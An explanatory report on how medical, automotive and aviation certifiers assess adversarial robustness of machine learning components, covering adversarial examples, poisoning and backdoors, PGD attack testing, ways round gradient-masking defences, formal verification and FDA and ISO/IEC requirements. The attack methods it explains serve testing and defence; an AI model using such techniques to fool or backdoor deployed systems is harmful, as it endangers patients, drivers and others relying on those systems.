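# How medical device, vehicle and aviation certifiers evaluate the adversarial robustness of machine learning components

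## Adversarial inputs and the bodies that approve products

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep its required performance when somebody deliberately disturbs its inputs. It concerns product regulators because machine learning components (software that gets its behaviour from training data instead of from rules a programmer wrote) now read X-rays, detect pedestrians and road signs for driving systems, and are beginning to enter aircraft. Each of these industries already had a procedure for deciding whether a product may go on sale or into service, but engineers built those procedures around worn parts, software bugs and human error. Since 2013 researchers have shown that learned components can also fail because a person who can change only the input can often choose the output.

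### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained a model to decide from a chest X-ray whether a patient has a collapsed lung. It was right on 94.9% of unaltered test images. They then computed pixel changes for each image that were too faint for a person to notice. With these changes added, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%. Their models for eye scans and skin photographs showed similar drops in accuracy.

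The standard statement of the problem is short. Let f be the model, x the input and y the correct answer. The attacker looks for a change d such that

‖d‖ ≤ e and f(x + d) ≠ y.

The double bars stand for the size of the change, which most work on images measures as the largest change to any single pixel value. A bound e of 4/255 then means that no pixel changes by more than 4 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, or 1.6% of the range. The bound is a convenient stand-in for "a person would still give the original answer", but real attackers need not respect it. Finlayson and colleagues also pasted a visible patch onto their X-rays, which exceeds any small bound, and accuracy again fell to 0%.

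Newer models have the same weakness. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. They counted an attack as successful only if the model named the attacker's chosen object, confirmed its presence and denied that the real one was there. At e = 4/255, they succeeded for 38.2% of image pairs. On video, 1/255 was enough for 35.9%. These figures show how little change the substitution needs, but attacking a fielded product would be harder, because the researchers had full access to the model and did not require the altered images to survive compression or rescaling.

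### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most widely used vocabulary for attacks on machine learning systems. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

An evasion attack feeds adversarial examples to a finished model while it is in use, and the attacker needs to control only the input. In data poisoning, someone tampers with training data to change how the trained model behaves. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the attacker adds a small mark to some training images and changes their labels, so that the trained model gives the attacker's answer whenever the mark appears. Such a model can pass an ordinary acceptance test because the test images do not carry the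 mark. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model and uses the answers to work out its architecture or parameters. Extraction does not change the model's output, but what the attacker learns can help them mount a stronger evasion attack later.

How much an attacker gains from knowing a model's parameters depends on the case. Finlayson and colleagues repeated their X-ray attack without using the target model. They computed the changes on a separate model of the same design, and the target still classified only 15.1% of the altered images correctly, so keeping a model's parameters secret helps only a little.

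Attackers outside the laboratory may not use this mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial fraud detector had marked as uncertain. The fraudsters had cropped, masked or blurred images. Any test of adversarial robustness therefore depends on a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they can access and what they want.

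### Why passing a rain test proves little about an attacker

Rain, fog and sensor noise also disturb inputs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test with 15 natural or technical disturbances, including snow, frost, blur and electronic noise, each at five severities. It measures average robustness, which is the probability that the model f still gives the correct output y for an input x, or f(c(x)) = y, when each corruption c is drawn roughly as often as it occurs in the world. Robustness to hostile disturbances is usually measured as a minimum, the lowest probability that f(x + d) = y for any disturbance d within the bound. A disturbance that would almost never occur naturally adds almost nothing to the average but can determine the minimum by itself.

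A simple model shows why an attacker can shift a score much further than random noise of the same size. Suppose the model scores an image by multiplying each of n pixel values by a weight and adding the results. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so most of the changes cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of each change so that every term moves the score in the same direction. If each pixel changes by e, the score moves by e × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With many thousands of pixels, this shift is large even when e is too small to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks behave enough like this model to have the same weakness.

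*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares random noise with deliberately chosen disturbances, measuring the size of each as its overall length across all pixels. If the boundary between two answers is fairly flat near the image, random noise must be about √n times larger than the smallest disturbance that changes the answer, where n is the number of pixel values, counting each colour channel separately. For a colour image 224 pixels square, n is 150,528 and the factor is about 388. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the possible directions can still succeed with a disturbance about ten times the minimum, which may remain hard to see.

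Experiments support the geometric argument. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and found that it misread 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on digits with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. Conversely, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already defeated still made a model noticeably steadier under ordinary disturbances. A developer's report of good results in bad weather is therefore useful to a certifier, but it doesn't measure adversarial robustness.

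Natural disturbances can also do serious damage, which a single score may hide. As a control, Finlayson and colleagues pasted patches of genuine X-ray images onto their test set. Accuracy fell only to 92.1%, but the model's ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones dropped from 0.937 to 0.539, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy this high is expected when most test images show healthy lungs.

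Few cardiovascular studies offer robustness guarantees or test their models against an adversary, according to the 2026 review *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*.

### Who decides, and when

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most higher-risk medical devices can be sold. It places each type of device in one of three classes according to the control it needs, and FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* explains that the class determines, among other things, what the manufacturer must submit. Class III, which includes implants and life-supporting products, generally requires premarket approval, the most demanding route. Many class II devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new type of lower-risk device can take the De Novo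 route and, according to an FDA presentation, can then serve as the comparison for later products. A study in the journal *Cureus*, covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* in July 2026, found that 1,376 of 1,430 listed AI devices had reached the market through 510(k).

In the European Union, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices hire a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products before sale. The notified body examines the technical file and the manufacturer's quality system and issues a certificate. The manufacturer then applies the CE mark and may sell across the Union. No central EU agency approves ordinary medical devices.

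In the EU, Japan and many other countries, a government authority grants type approval, which confirms before sale that a vehicle type meets the rules. The authority usually relies on tests by a designated technical service. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards without prior government approval. Government scrutiny there comes mostly after sale, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can buy and test cars, investigate defects and order recalls.

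Aviation authorities get involved earliest. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certify the design of an aircraft type before it enters service. Early in the project, the authority settles which rules apply, then agrees with the applicant how to show compliance with each. These discussions matter a great deal for a learned component because existing methods rely on engineers being able to trace software line by line to a written requirement.

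### What binds and what does not

These bodies work with texts that differ greatly in legal force. Statutes and the regulations made under them bind everyone in the market, and a product that violates them cannot lawfully be sold or operated. A regulator's guidance explains how it interprets the law and what evidence it would like to see. A manufacturer may use a different approach if the result still satisfies the law, but it should expect questions.

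Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US company UL publish voluntary standards. Although the clauses in these standards often use the word "shall", they bind only firms that claim to follow the standard. A standard gains legal weight when a law, regulator or contract refers to it. The EU, for instance, presumes that a product meets a legal requirement if it follows a standard the EU has officially listed for that requirement.

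Private assessment carries even less legal authority. A company pays an assessor to check its product against a standard, and the certificate may impress customers or insurers, but it gives the company no right to sell the product. Many notified bodies are also private firms, but EU law gives their certificates legal effect.

The NIST taxonomy is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues state that it creates no legal requirement and warn that "guidance" is not meant in its regulatory sense. Neither binding nor voluntary texts show what applicants actually filed, and companies and authorities keep much of the filed material confidential.

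### Between safety engineering and security engineering

Safety engineers ask how a system might hurt people through faults and accidents. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists safety engineers' usual steps: identify hazards, estimate each one's likelihood and severity, design safeguards, write safety requirements, verify that the system meets them, and monitor it in service. Security engineers start from a deliberate attacker and protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information with tools such as access control and encryption. The UK Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) still treats hazard analysis and security as distinct activities within a project, each with its own chapter.

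Adversarial examples fit poorly into safety analysis because nothing has broken. The sensor works, the processor runs the code correctly, and the model computes what its training led it to compute. Estimates of likelihood also become less reliable, because an attacker deliberately seeks out rare inputs. Redundancy, a common safety measure, helps less too. It relies on channels failing independently, but Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the same adversarial example often fools models with different architectures and different training data.

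An adversarial attack may not involve a security intrusion. Finlayson and colleagues stress that a person can steer a model just by submitting data, without access to the model or the computers that host it. They imagine attacks by authorised insiders, such as a dermatologist who adds noise to skin photographs so that an insurer's model confirms unnecessary surgery, or an ophthalmologist who fixes a patch to a camera lens. Encryption would not prevent these attacks, because the image is altered before it is sent. There is also no faulty line of code to fix, and retraining the model may only move the weakness elsewhere. A safety team and a security team can each complete their normal work and leave this problem to the other. The National Academies conclude that systems with learned components will need new defence strategies.

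### Operating limits and the safety case

Certifiers in all these sectors rely on the operational design domain (ODD), the set of stated conditions under which a system or learned component is meant to work. The idea predates the problem of adversarial inputs. The National Academies' example is a driving system designed only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. Such a system should detect when it has left those conditions and refuse to operate, but if the detector is itself a learned component, it will make errors too. Conditions can also change unnoticed. A medical model trained on patients at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital that serves veterans or a rural area.

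An operational design domain (ODD) of this kind describes roads, light and weather. A stop sign with a carefully designed sticker, on a dry road at noon, is within it. Staying within the ODD therefore does not protect against an attacker unless its conditions also specify who can reach the inputs, as they might for a scanner in a locked room on an isolated network.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of this approach. Under the standard, every safety claim needs evidence and reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. To support the claim that a car stops at stop signs, a developer might present test results for each combination of light and weather in the ODD and argue that these combinations cover the roads where the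 car will drive. To extend the claim to altered signs, the developer must first specify a threat model. The evidence must then show either that the machine learning model withstands the attacks in the threat model or that another part of the car prevents harm when the machine learning model misreads a sign.

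## How robustness is measured: attacks, sampling and proof

A developer can gather evidence of robustness by attacking a model, by testing it on a random sample of inputs, or by proving mathematically that no input in a stated set makes it fail. Each method depends on a disturbance set, which is the set of altered inputs that the result covers. It might contain every image within a distance e of a test image, every rotation of up to 5 degrees, or every position another aircraft could occupy in some region. Someone has to choose this set before the work starts, and the evidence does not cover attackers who can produce inputs outside it.

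### Attack testing

An attack test starts from a finished model, labelled test inputs and a bound e. It produces altered inputs that the model gets wrong. Most testers use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made standard with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD relies on the loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct answer y. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, gives the direction in which to change the pixels so that L rises fastest. From a random starting point within the bound, the tester repeats one update:

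xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + a × sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel moves by the same step a. P then brings any pixel that has moved more than e from its original value back within that limit. The search can get stuck, so testers run many steps and restart from other random points. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of size e and is much weaker.

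Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly under every attack tried. If a model gets 90 of 100 images right and the attacks flip 35 of those, its robust accuracy is 55%. This figure is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by feeding the altered image to the model, but a failed attack shows only that one search, with a certain number of steps and restarts, found no image that causes an error.

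The tester also chooses ε, the limit on the size of the perturbation. High robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 is not evidence that a model will withstand a visible patch on an X-ray or a sticker on a road sign.

### Defences that only looked strong

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine image-classifier defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient so that PGD had no useful direction to follow. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

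A defence that rounds pixel values to a few coarse levels can make a model appear more robust than it is. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then makes no progress, and the developer records a high robust accuracy. An attacker who knows about the rounding leaves it out when computing the gradient, then applies the resulting changes to the real model's input. If the defence resizes images at random instead, the attacker averages the gradient over many random resizings.

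An adaptive attack is one built with full knowledge of the defence. By 2020, researchers routinely tried adaptive attacks on their own new defences, but many still did it badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes how to circumvent 13 published defences whose developers had tried such attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for 12 defences of language models.

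More recent evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for software that verifies neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 60 tasks, some of which contain adversarial examples deliberately hidden from PGD. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found violating inputs in 45 of the tasks, while SuperSimple, a baseline tool that searches with PGD, found none. Because the tasks are synthetic, the results show that PGD can miss adversarial examples but give little indication of how often it does.

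Another set of tasks used traffic-sign classifiers whose internal values are mostly rounded to +1 or −1, which causes the same problem with gradients as rounded pixels do. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 36 of the 45 tasks, the second-placed tool found them for 22, and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, found one for a single task. A certifier who saw only PyRAT's results might have thought these classifiers were fairly robust.

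### Sampling

In a sampling test, the tester draws inputs at random from some distribution, runs the model on them and counts the failures. The count gives an upper limit on the failure rate at a stated level of confidence. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%, and it is smaller for any higher p. A developer who runs 3,000 independent trials without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. When there are no failures, the 95% limit is roughly 3/n, so a claim of less than one failure in a million needs about 3 million trials. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%.

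Test images need to be independent of the training images for measured accuracy to be reliable. Brat's slides on approving learned components in aviation, *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, describe image sets that NASA researchers cut from video. Frames taken close together are nearly identical, so measured accuracy comes out far too high when some go into training and their neighbours into the test set. The NASA team therefore split the video into blocks and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks. They also expected images in service to differ from the training images, so they built a series of test sets at increasing distance from the training data to see where performance fell off.

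Even a perfect random sample does not measure what an attacker can do. Suppose the inputs that fool a model make up one billionth of the distribution. Three thousand random draws will miss them 99.9997% of the time, and ordinary users will rarely encounter one. But an attacker can search for a failing input with PGD or reuse a published one, and may then succeed on every attempt. The 0.1% limit applies to inputs drawn the same way as the tester's sample, not to inputs an attacker selects. Adding random noise to the sample does not solve this problem, because a well-chosen change can alter the answer while being far smaller than the random noise needed to do so.

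Statistical methods such as multi-level splitting can find rare failures with fewer trials. The tester draws a batch of inputs, keeps those that came closest to failing, draws new ones near them and repeats. Multiplying together the fractions of inputs kept in each round gives an estimate of the failure probability, even when it is far too small for plain sampling to measure. The estimate still depends on the input distribution the tester chose, but any failing input found along the way is useful evidence of weakness.

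### Proof

A mathematical proof covers every input in the disturbance set, including the one an attacker would choose. The simplest case is a model with three inputs that multiplies them by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results and says yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the score for one particular input is 0.6 above the threshold, and an attacker can change each of the three values by up to e. The most damaging choice is to lower the first value, raise the second and lower the third, each by the full e. That lowers the score by

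2e + 1e + 0.5e = 3.5e.

The answer cannot change as long as 3.5e is less than 0.6, which means e must be below about 0.17. This covers infinitely many altered inputs, none of which had to be tested.

At e = 0.18 the same choice lowers the score by 0.63 and flips the decision. PGD would find this change almost at once, since the signs of the weights give the direction. Even though this model has only three inputs, changes drawn uniformly at random from the same range would flip the decision only about once in 10,000 trials. A tester who ran 3,000 trials would see no failure three times out of four.

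Real networks are harder to verify because they are not linear. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes on z if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single values. The tool starts with the range x − e to x + e for every input, calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron in the first layer can take, and continues layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct answer is still above the highest possible score for every other answer, this proves that no input within those ranges can change the network's answer.

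Simple ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two neurons always compute the same value, somewhere between 0 and 2, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives anything from −2 to 2, because the ranges don't record that the two values are always equal. Better tools therefore enclose each bent neuron between two straight lines and track how it depends on the original input. The whole network can then be treated much like the three-input example, though the computed range may be somewhat wider than the true one.

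If the slack is too great for the tool to decide, it splits the problem on an uncertain neuron, with one case where z is positive and one where it is negative. The neuron follows a straight line exactly in each case. This procedure, called branch and bound, can settle any question about a ReLU network given enough time, but every split may double the number of cases. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in 2026 combine straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

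Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a tool completes the proof. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while an attack test gives an upper bound. One network in the competition, trained to be easy to verify, classified 83.54% of unaltered images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At e = 2/255, α,β-CROWN completed the proof for 66.04% of the images and ran out of time on another 6.58%, so the true figure is between about 66% and 73%. At 8/255, the same design had a certified accuracy of only 35.49% and an accuracy on unaltered images of 57.19%. Ordinary networks exceed 95% on unaltered images, so a developer who wants provable robustness currently has to accept many more errors on them.

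### Randomised smoothing

Networks too large for bound propagation can sometimes get a guarantee by another route. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter replaced a model f with a vote. To classify an image, they add random noise to it many times, run f on each noisy copy and take the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, no disturbance with an overall length below R can change the outcome of the vote, where

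R = s × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Intuitively, a small shift of the image moves the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap and the vote can change only a little.

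Sampling gives a guarantee against an attacker here, because the theorem connects the vote at one image to the votes at all nearby images. The guarantee is still statistical, since the developer has to estimate p from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. The guarantee also covers only the vote, not the original model, so a product would have to run the model many times for each decision.

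On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they certified 49% of answers at a length of 0.5. A change of that length alters each pixel value by a third of one brightness step if it is spread evenly over a 224-pixel-square colour image, but it could be quite visible if it is concentrated on a few pixels.

### ACAS Xu

The first major aviation example of such a proof involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft and advises a weak or strong turn to either side, or reports that there is no conflict. Its designers had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks that could replace the table and together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300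 ReLU neurons in six layers.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, the 3/n rule would only put the failure rate below two in a million. And as Katz, Barrett and colleagues argue in *Reluplex* (2017), simulations cannot show that a continuous network has no faulty region between the tested points. They wrote a solver, also called Reluplex, and used it to check ten properties. One is that a network never reports "no conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

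The solver proved that property for all 42 networks tested, in about eight hours in total. It proved another property for 41 networks after 110 hours but timed out on the remaining four. It also timed out on a property that forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. After 11 hours it found an input that violated a property about consistent advice. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged those failures acceptable. They warned that the solver's rounded arithmetic meant its results were not guaranteed to be correct, although they added checks to keep the errors small.

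Engineers defined these disturbance sets as ranges of physical quantities, such as distances and angles, so a proof covers every encounter within those ranges. These ranges are easier to interpret than a bound on pixels. The proof does not cover an attacker who falsifies the other aircraft's reported position, because the network would then give correct advice for an encounter that is not taking place.

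### What verification tools handled in 2025 and 2026

Nine years later, the ACAS Xu networks are an easy test. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each, and settled many in only a few seconds.

The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of tasks in 2025. In 2026, eleven teams took part, with 24 regular and 6 extended sets. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks. Vibecheck, which two researchers had built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the tasks, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

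| Task | Parameters | Disturbance set | Proved | Violation found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | Ranges of position and speed | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Includes changes of 5–40% to 2–16 sensor values | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | Boxes around reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
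| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 1 to 15 brightness steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 1 brightness step | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard its robustness is to prove. α,β-CROWN completed all 18 proofs for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but did not resolve over a third of the tasks for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and straight lines bound those operations less tightly.

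The size of the disturbance the proposers allow matters at least as much. The indoor task allows camera shifts of around a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of around a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Proofs at that scale are a technical achievement, but a robot's camera shakes by more than that whenever the robot moves. The sentence task has a different weakness. Its proposers reworded each sentence automatically, turned the results into lists of numbers and drew the smallest box that contains them. The proof does not cover an attacker's rewording if it falls outside that box.

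Work on language models is at an early stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a bounding method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and checks whether the model's predicted next word fragment stays the same under very small changes to the numbers that represent the text. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. This is not a strict proof, because the method relies on an estimate of its error, multiplied by a safety factor. Random sampling and PGD found wrong certificates when the factor was 1.5 but none when it was 2.

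Verification tools also make mistakes. Excluding Agate, an early prototype with a known bug, Ladner and colleagues counted 180 wrong or unsupported verdicts in the regular tasks. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, produced 94 of them, and the winner produced one. When a tool reports a violation, the organisers can check it by running the network on the offending input. They can catch a wrong proof only if another tool finds a violation or the task has a known answer. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but the proposers had removed most cases with adversarial examples, so wrong proofs could easily go unnoticed. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that can be checked. Until then, a certifier has reason to ask for evidence about the tool as well as the network.

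### The ISO/IEC 24029 standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are turning these methods into a common procedure in a three-part series. Part 1, ISO/IEC (2021), is a technical report that surveys existing methods. Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023), is a full standard on formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include the proofs above. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC listed it as under development in June.

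Part 2 standardises how to state a robustness claim and how to choose a method for proving it. The user must describe the domain, the set of possible inputs, using clearly defined attributes such as image size or viewing angle. One kind of claim is stability, meaning the output stays the same across a domain. Under a draft of part 2, ISO/IEC (2022), a stability criterion has to hold over the whole domain, and a set of examples is not enough. The published text allows for both natural and adversarial changes. It also states that a proof around one test image does not extend to other images. Claims about all possible inputs are easier to write for systems like air traffic collision avoidance, where each input has a physical meaning, than for images.

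The draft of part 3, ISO/IEC (2025), gives more detail on procedure. An organisation that follows it must document the intended domain, set a pass threshold before the assessment and justify the choice. The organisation must also test meaningful combinations of disturbances and, once the system is in use, regularly collect new data and check the system against the same thresholds. The draft states that statistical methods "are not sound", meaning that they cannot guarantee the absence of failures.

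The ISO/IEC draft gives hostile inputs one short paragraph at the end, which recommends measuring how often the model misclassifies inputs under a fixed maximum disturbance and lists FGSM and PGD as possible ways to create the disturbed inputs. It does not require adaptive attacks, and it sets no minimum number of steps or restarts and no value for the maximum disturbance. The organisation under assessment makes all of these choices, along with the domain and the pass threshold. One manufacturer could run FGSM at 1/255 and another could spend months on adaptive attacks at 8/255, and both could correctly report that they had followed the draft.

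## What the FDA asks for and what its public files show

In the United States, a manufacturer must supply security evidence for almost any medical device that contains software and a port. The law requires some of this evidence, and FDA recommends much more. But neither the law nor FDA's guidance on cybersecurity and AI specifies an attack method such as PGD, a disturbance size or a minimum robust accuracy. The manufacturer chooses the tests, much as it would under the ISO/IEC drafts, except that an FDA reviewer can reject the choice and delay the sale.

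### The texts in force in December 2026

Congress added section 524B, on cybersecurity, to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act at the end of 2022. FDA's final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), explains how to comply with it. FDA issued this edition on 3 February 2026 to replace one from June 2025, mainly to match a new regulation on manufacturers' quality systems that took effect the day before. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) treated it as current in June 2026.

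FDA's AI-specific recommendations are in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was published for comment on 7 January 2025 and is still a draft. FDA's web page for it carried the label "Not for implementation" in July 2026, and Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers, still described it as a draft in a review dated 22 October. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on its "B-list", which covers documents the agency's device centre will finish if resources permit. The draft also refers readers to a 2023 edition of the cybersecurity guidance that FDA has since replaced twice.

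Both documents are guidance, so "should" in them indicates only a recommendation to manufacturers. The table shows the status of the main evidence.

| Evidence | Standing | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale | Required for cyber devices | Section 524B |
| Processes that keep the device secure, including patches | Required for cyber devices | Section 524B |
| List of software components | Required for cyber devices | Section 524B |
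| Threat model, security risk assessment, penetration test report | Recommended | Cybersecurity guidance |
| Account of how the security tests address the model's own risks | Proposed recommendation | AI draft |
| Adversarial training and input checks against evasion | Proposed for consideration | AI draft |
| Named attack, disturbance size or minimum robust accuracy | Absent | None of the three |

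### What makes a product a "cyber device"

Section 524B applies to any "cyber device" that goes through one of FDA's main premarket routes, including 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval. A product is a cyber device if it can connect to the internet, contains software that the manufacturer validated, installed or authorised, and has technical features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

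The FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly, reasoning that if a device can go online, someone may eventually put it online. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cloud services count, and so does a USB, Ethernet or serial port, whether or not the manufacturer intended it for a connection. A machine that a technician plugs into for a few minutes during servicing is therefore a cyber device.

The manufacturer of a cyber device must file a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. These include releasing patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. The manufacturer must also supply a software bill of materials listing every commercial,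 open-source and off-the-shelf component.

The FDA defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit, which includes a model's tendency to misread adversarial examples. The duties to patch vulnerabilities and list software components suit this weakness less well. No patch reliably removes it, and a component list can show which neural network library a product uses but not how easily an attacker can fool the network.

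Poor security can also cause a 510(k) submission to fail. FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nurses' station that lacks the encryption to withstand a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer cannot supply adequate data, FDA would probably find the software not substantially equivalent to the older product, because nurses need accurate alarms. A reviewer could apply the same reasoning to an image classifier that is easier to fool than its predecessor, although FDA's guidance contains no such example.

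### A stroke detector and its threat model

Software that looks for signs of stroke on CT scans and alerts a specialist runs on an ordinary computer, so it is "software as a medical device", which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* distinguishes from software built into medical hardware. The FDA authorised the first such stroke product, from Viz.ai, through the De Novo route in 2018. A company with a new product of this kind would normally file a 510(k).

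The manufacturer begins with the intended use, which determines how much robustness it has to show. Suppose the software only moves suspected strokes to the top of a radiologist's list, and the radiologist still reads every scan. An attacker who causes the software to miss a stroke would leave the patient in the ordinary queue, which is dangerous because brain tissue dies quickly. If the hospital relied on the software alone, the same attack could send the patient home untreated.

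FDA recommends that manufacturers' threat models treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an attacker on the network can alter, drop or replay data. For the stroke detector, the attacker could change a scan on its way from the scanner to the software. The natural defence is for the scanner to attach a cryptographic code computed from the image and a secret key, and for the software to reject any image whose code does not match.

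This defence protects an image only after the scanner has signed it. FDA warns that cryptographic authentication verifies the integrity of data but not its validity. Someone who interferes with the scanner, or an authorised employee who alters the image before the scanner signs it, gets past the check. Finlayson and colleagues had these insiders in mind.

The FDA also recommends checking that incoming data has the expected format and that values fall within safe limits. Such a check would stop a corrupted file but not a well-made adversarial example. For example, radiologists often view head scans over a range of 80 density units. If the software converts that range to the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, a change of 4/255 is about 1.3 density units, which is less than the usual noise in a head scan, so every altered value would still look plausible.

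In its guidance, FDA also asks for the threat model to cover the supply chain. A manufacturer that starts from a model someone else trained, or buys labelled scans from a contractor, has to consider whether either could carry a backdoor. FDA also asks for a "multi-patient harm view", a diagram and explanation of how one attack could hurt many patients at once. Its example is a ward of bedside monitors that all restart together. For the stroke detector, the obvious case is a poisoned update that reaches every hospital on the same night.

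### The risk file and the AAMI reports

Medical device makers manage safety risks under ISO 14971, an international standard that combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, published CR34971 to apply that standard to machine learning. The report keeps ISO 14971's process and adds hazards typical of machine learning, such as unrepresentative training data and users who trust the output too much. FDA has recognised CR34971, which lets manufacturers cite it in submissions. FDA also recommends in the AI draft that manufacturers take the report's considerations into account, but following it is voluntary.

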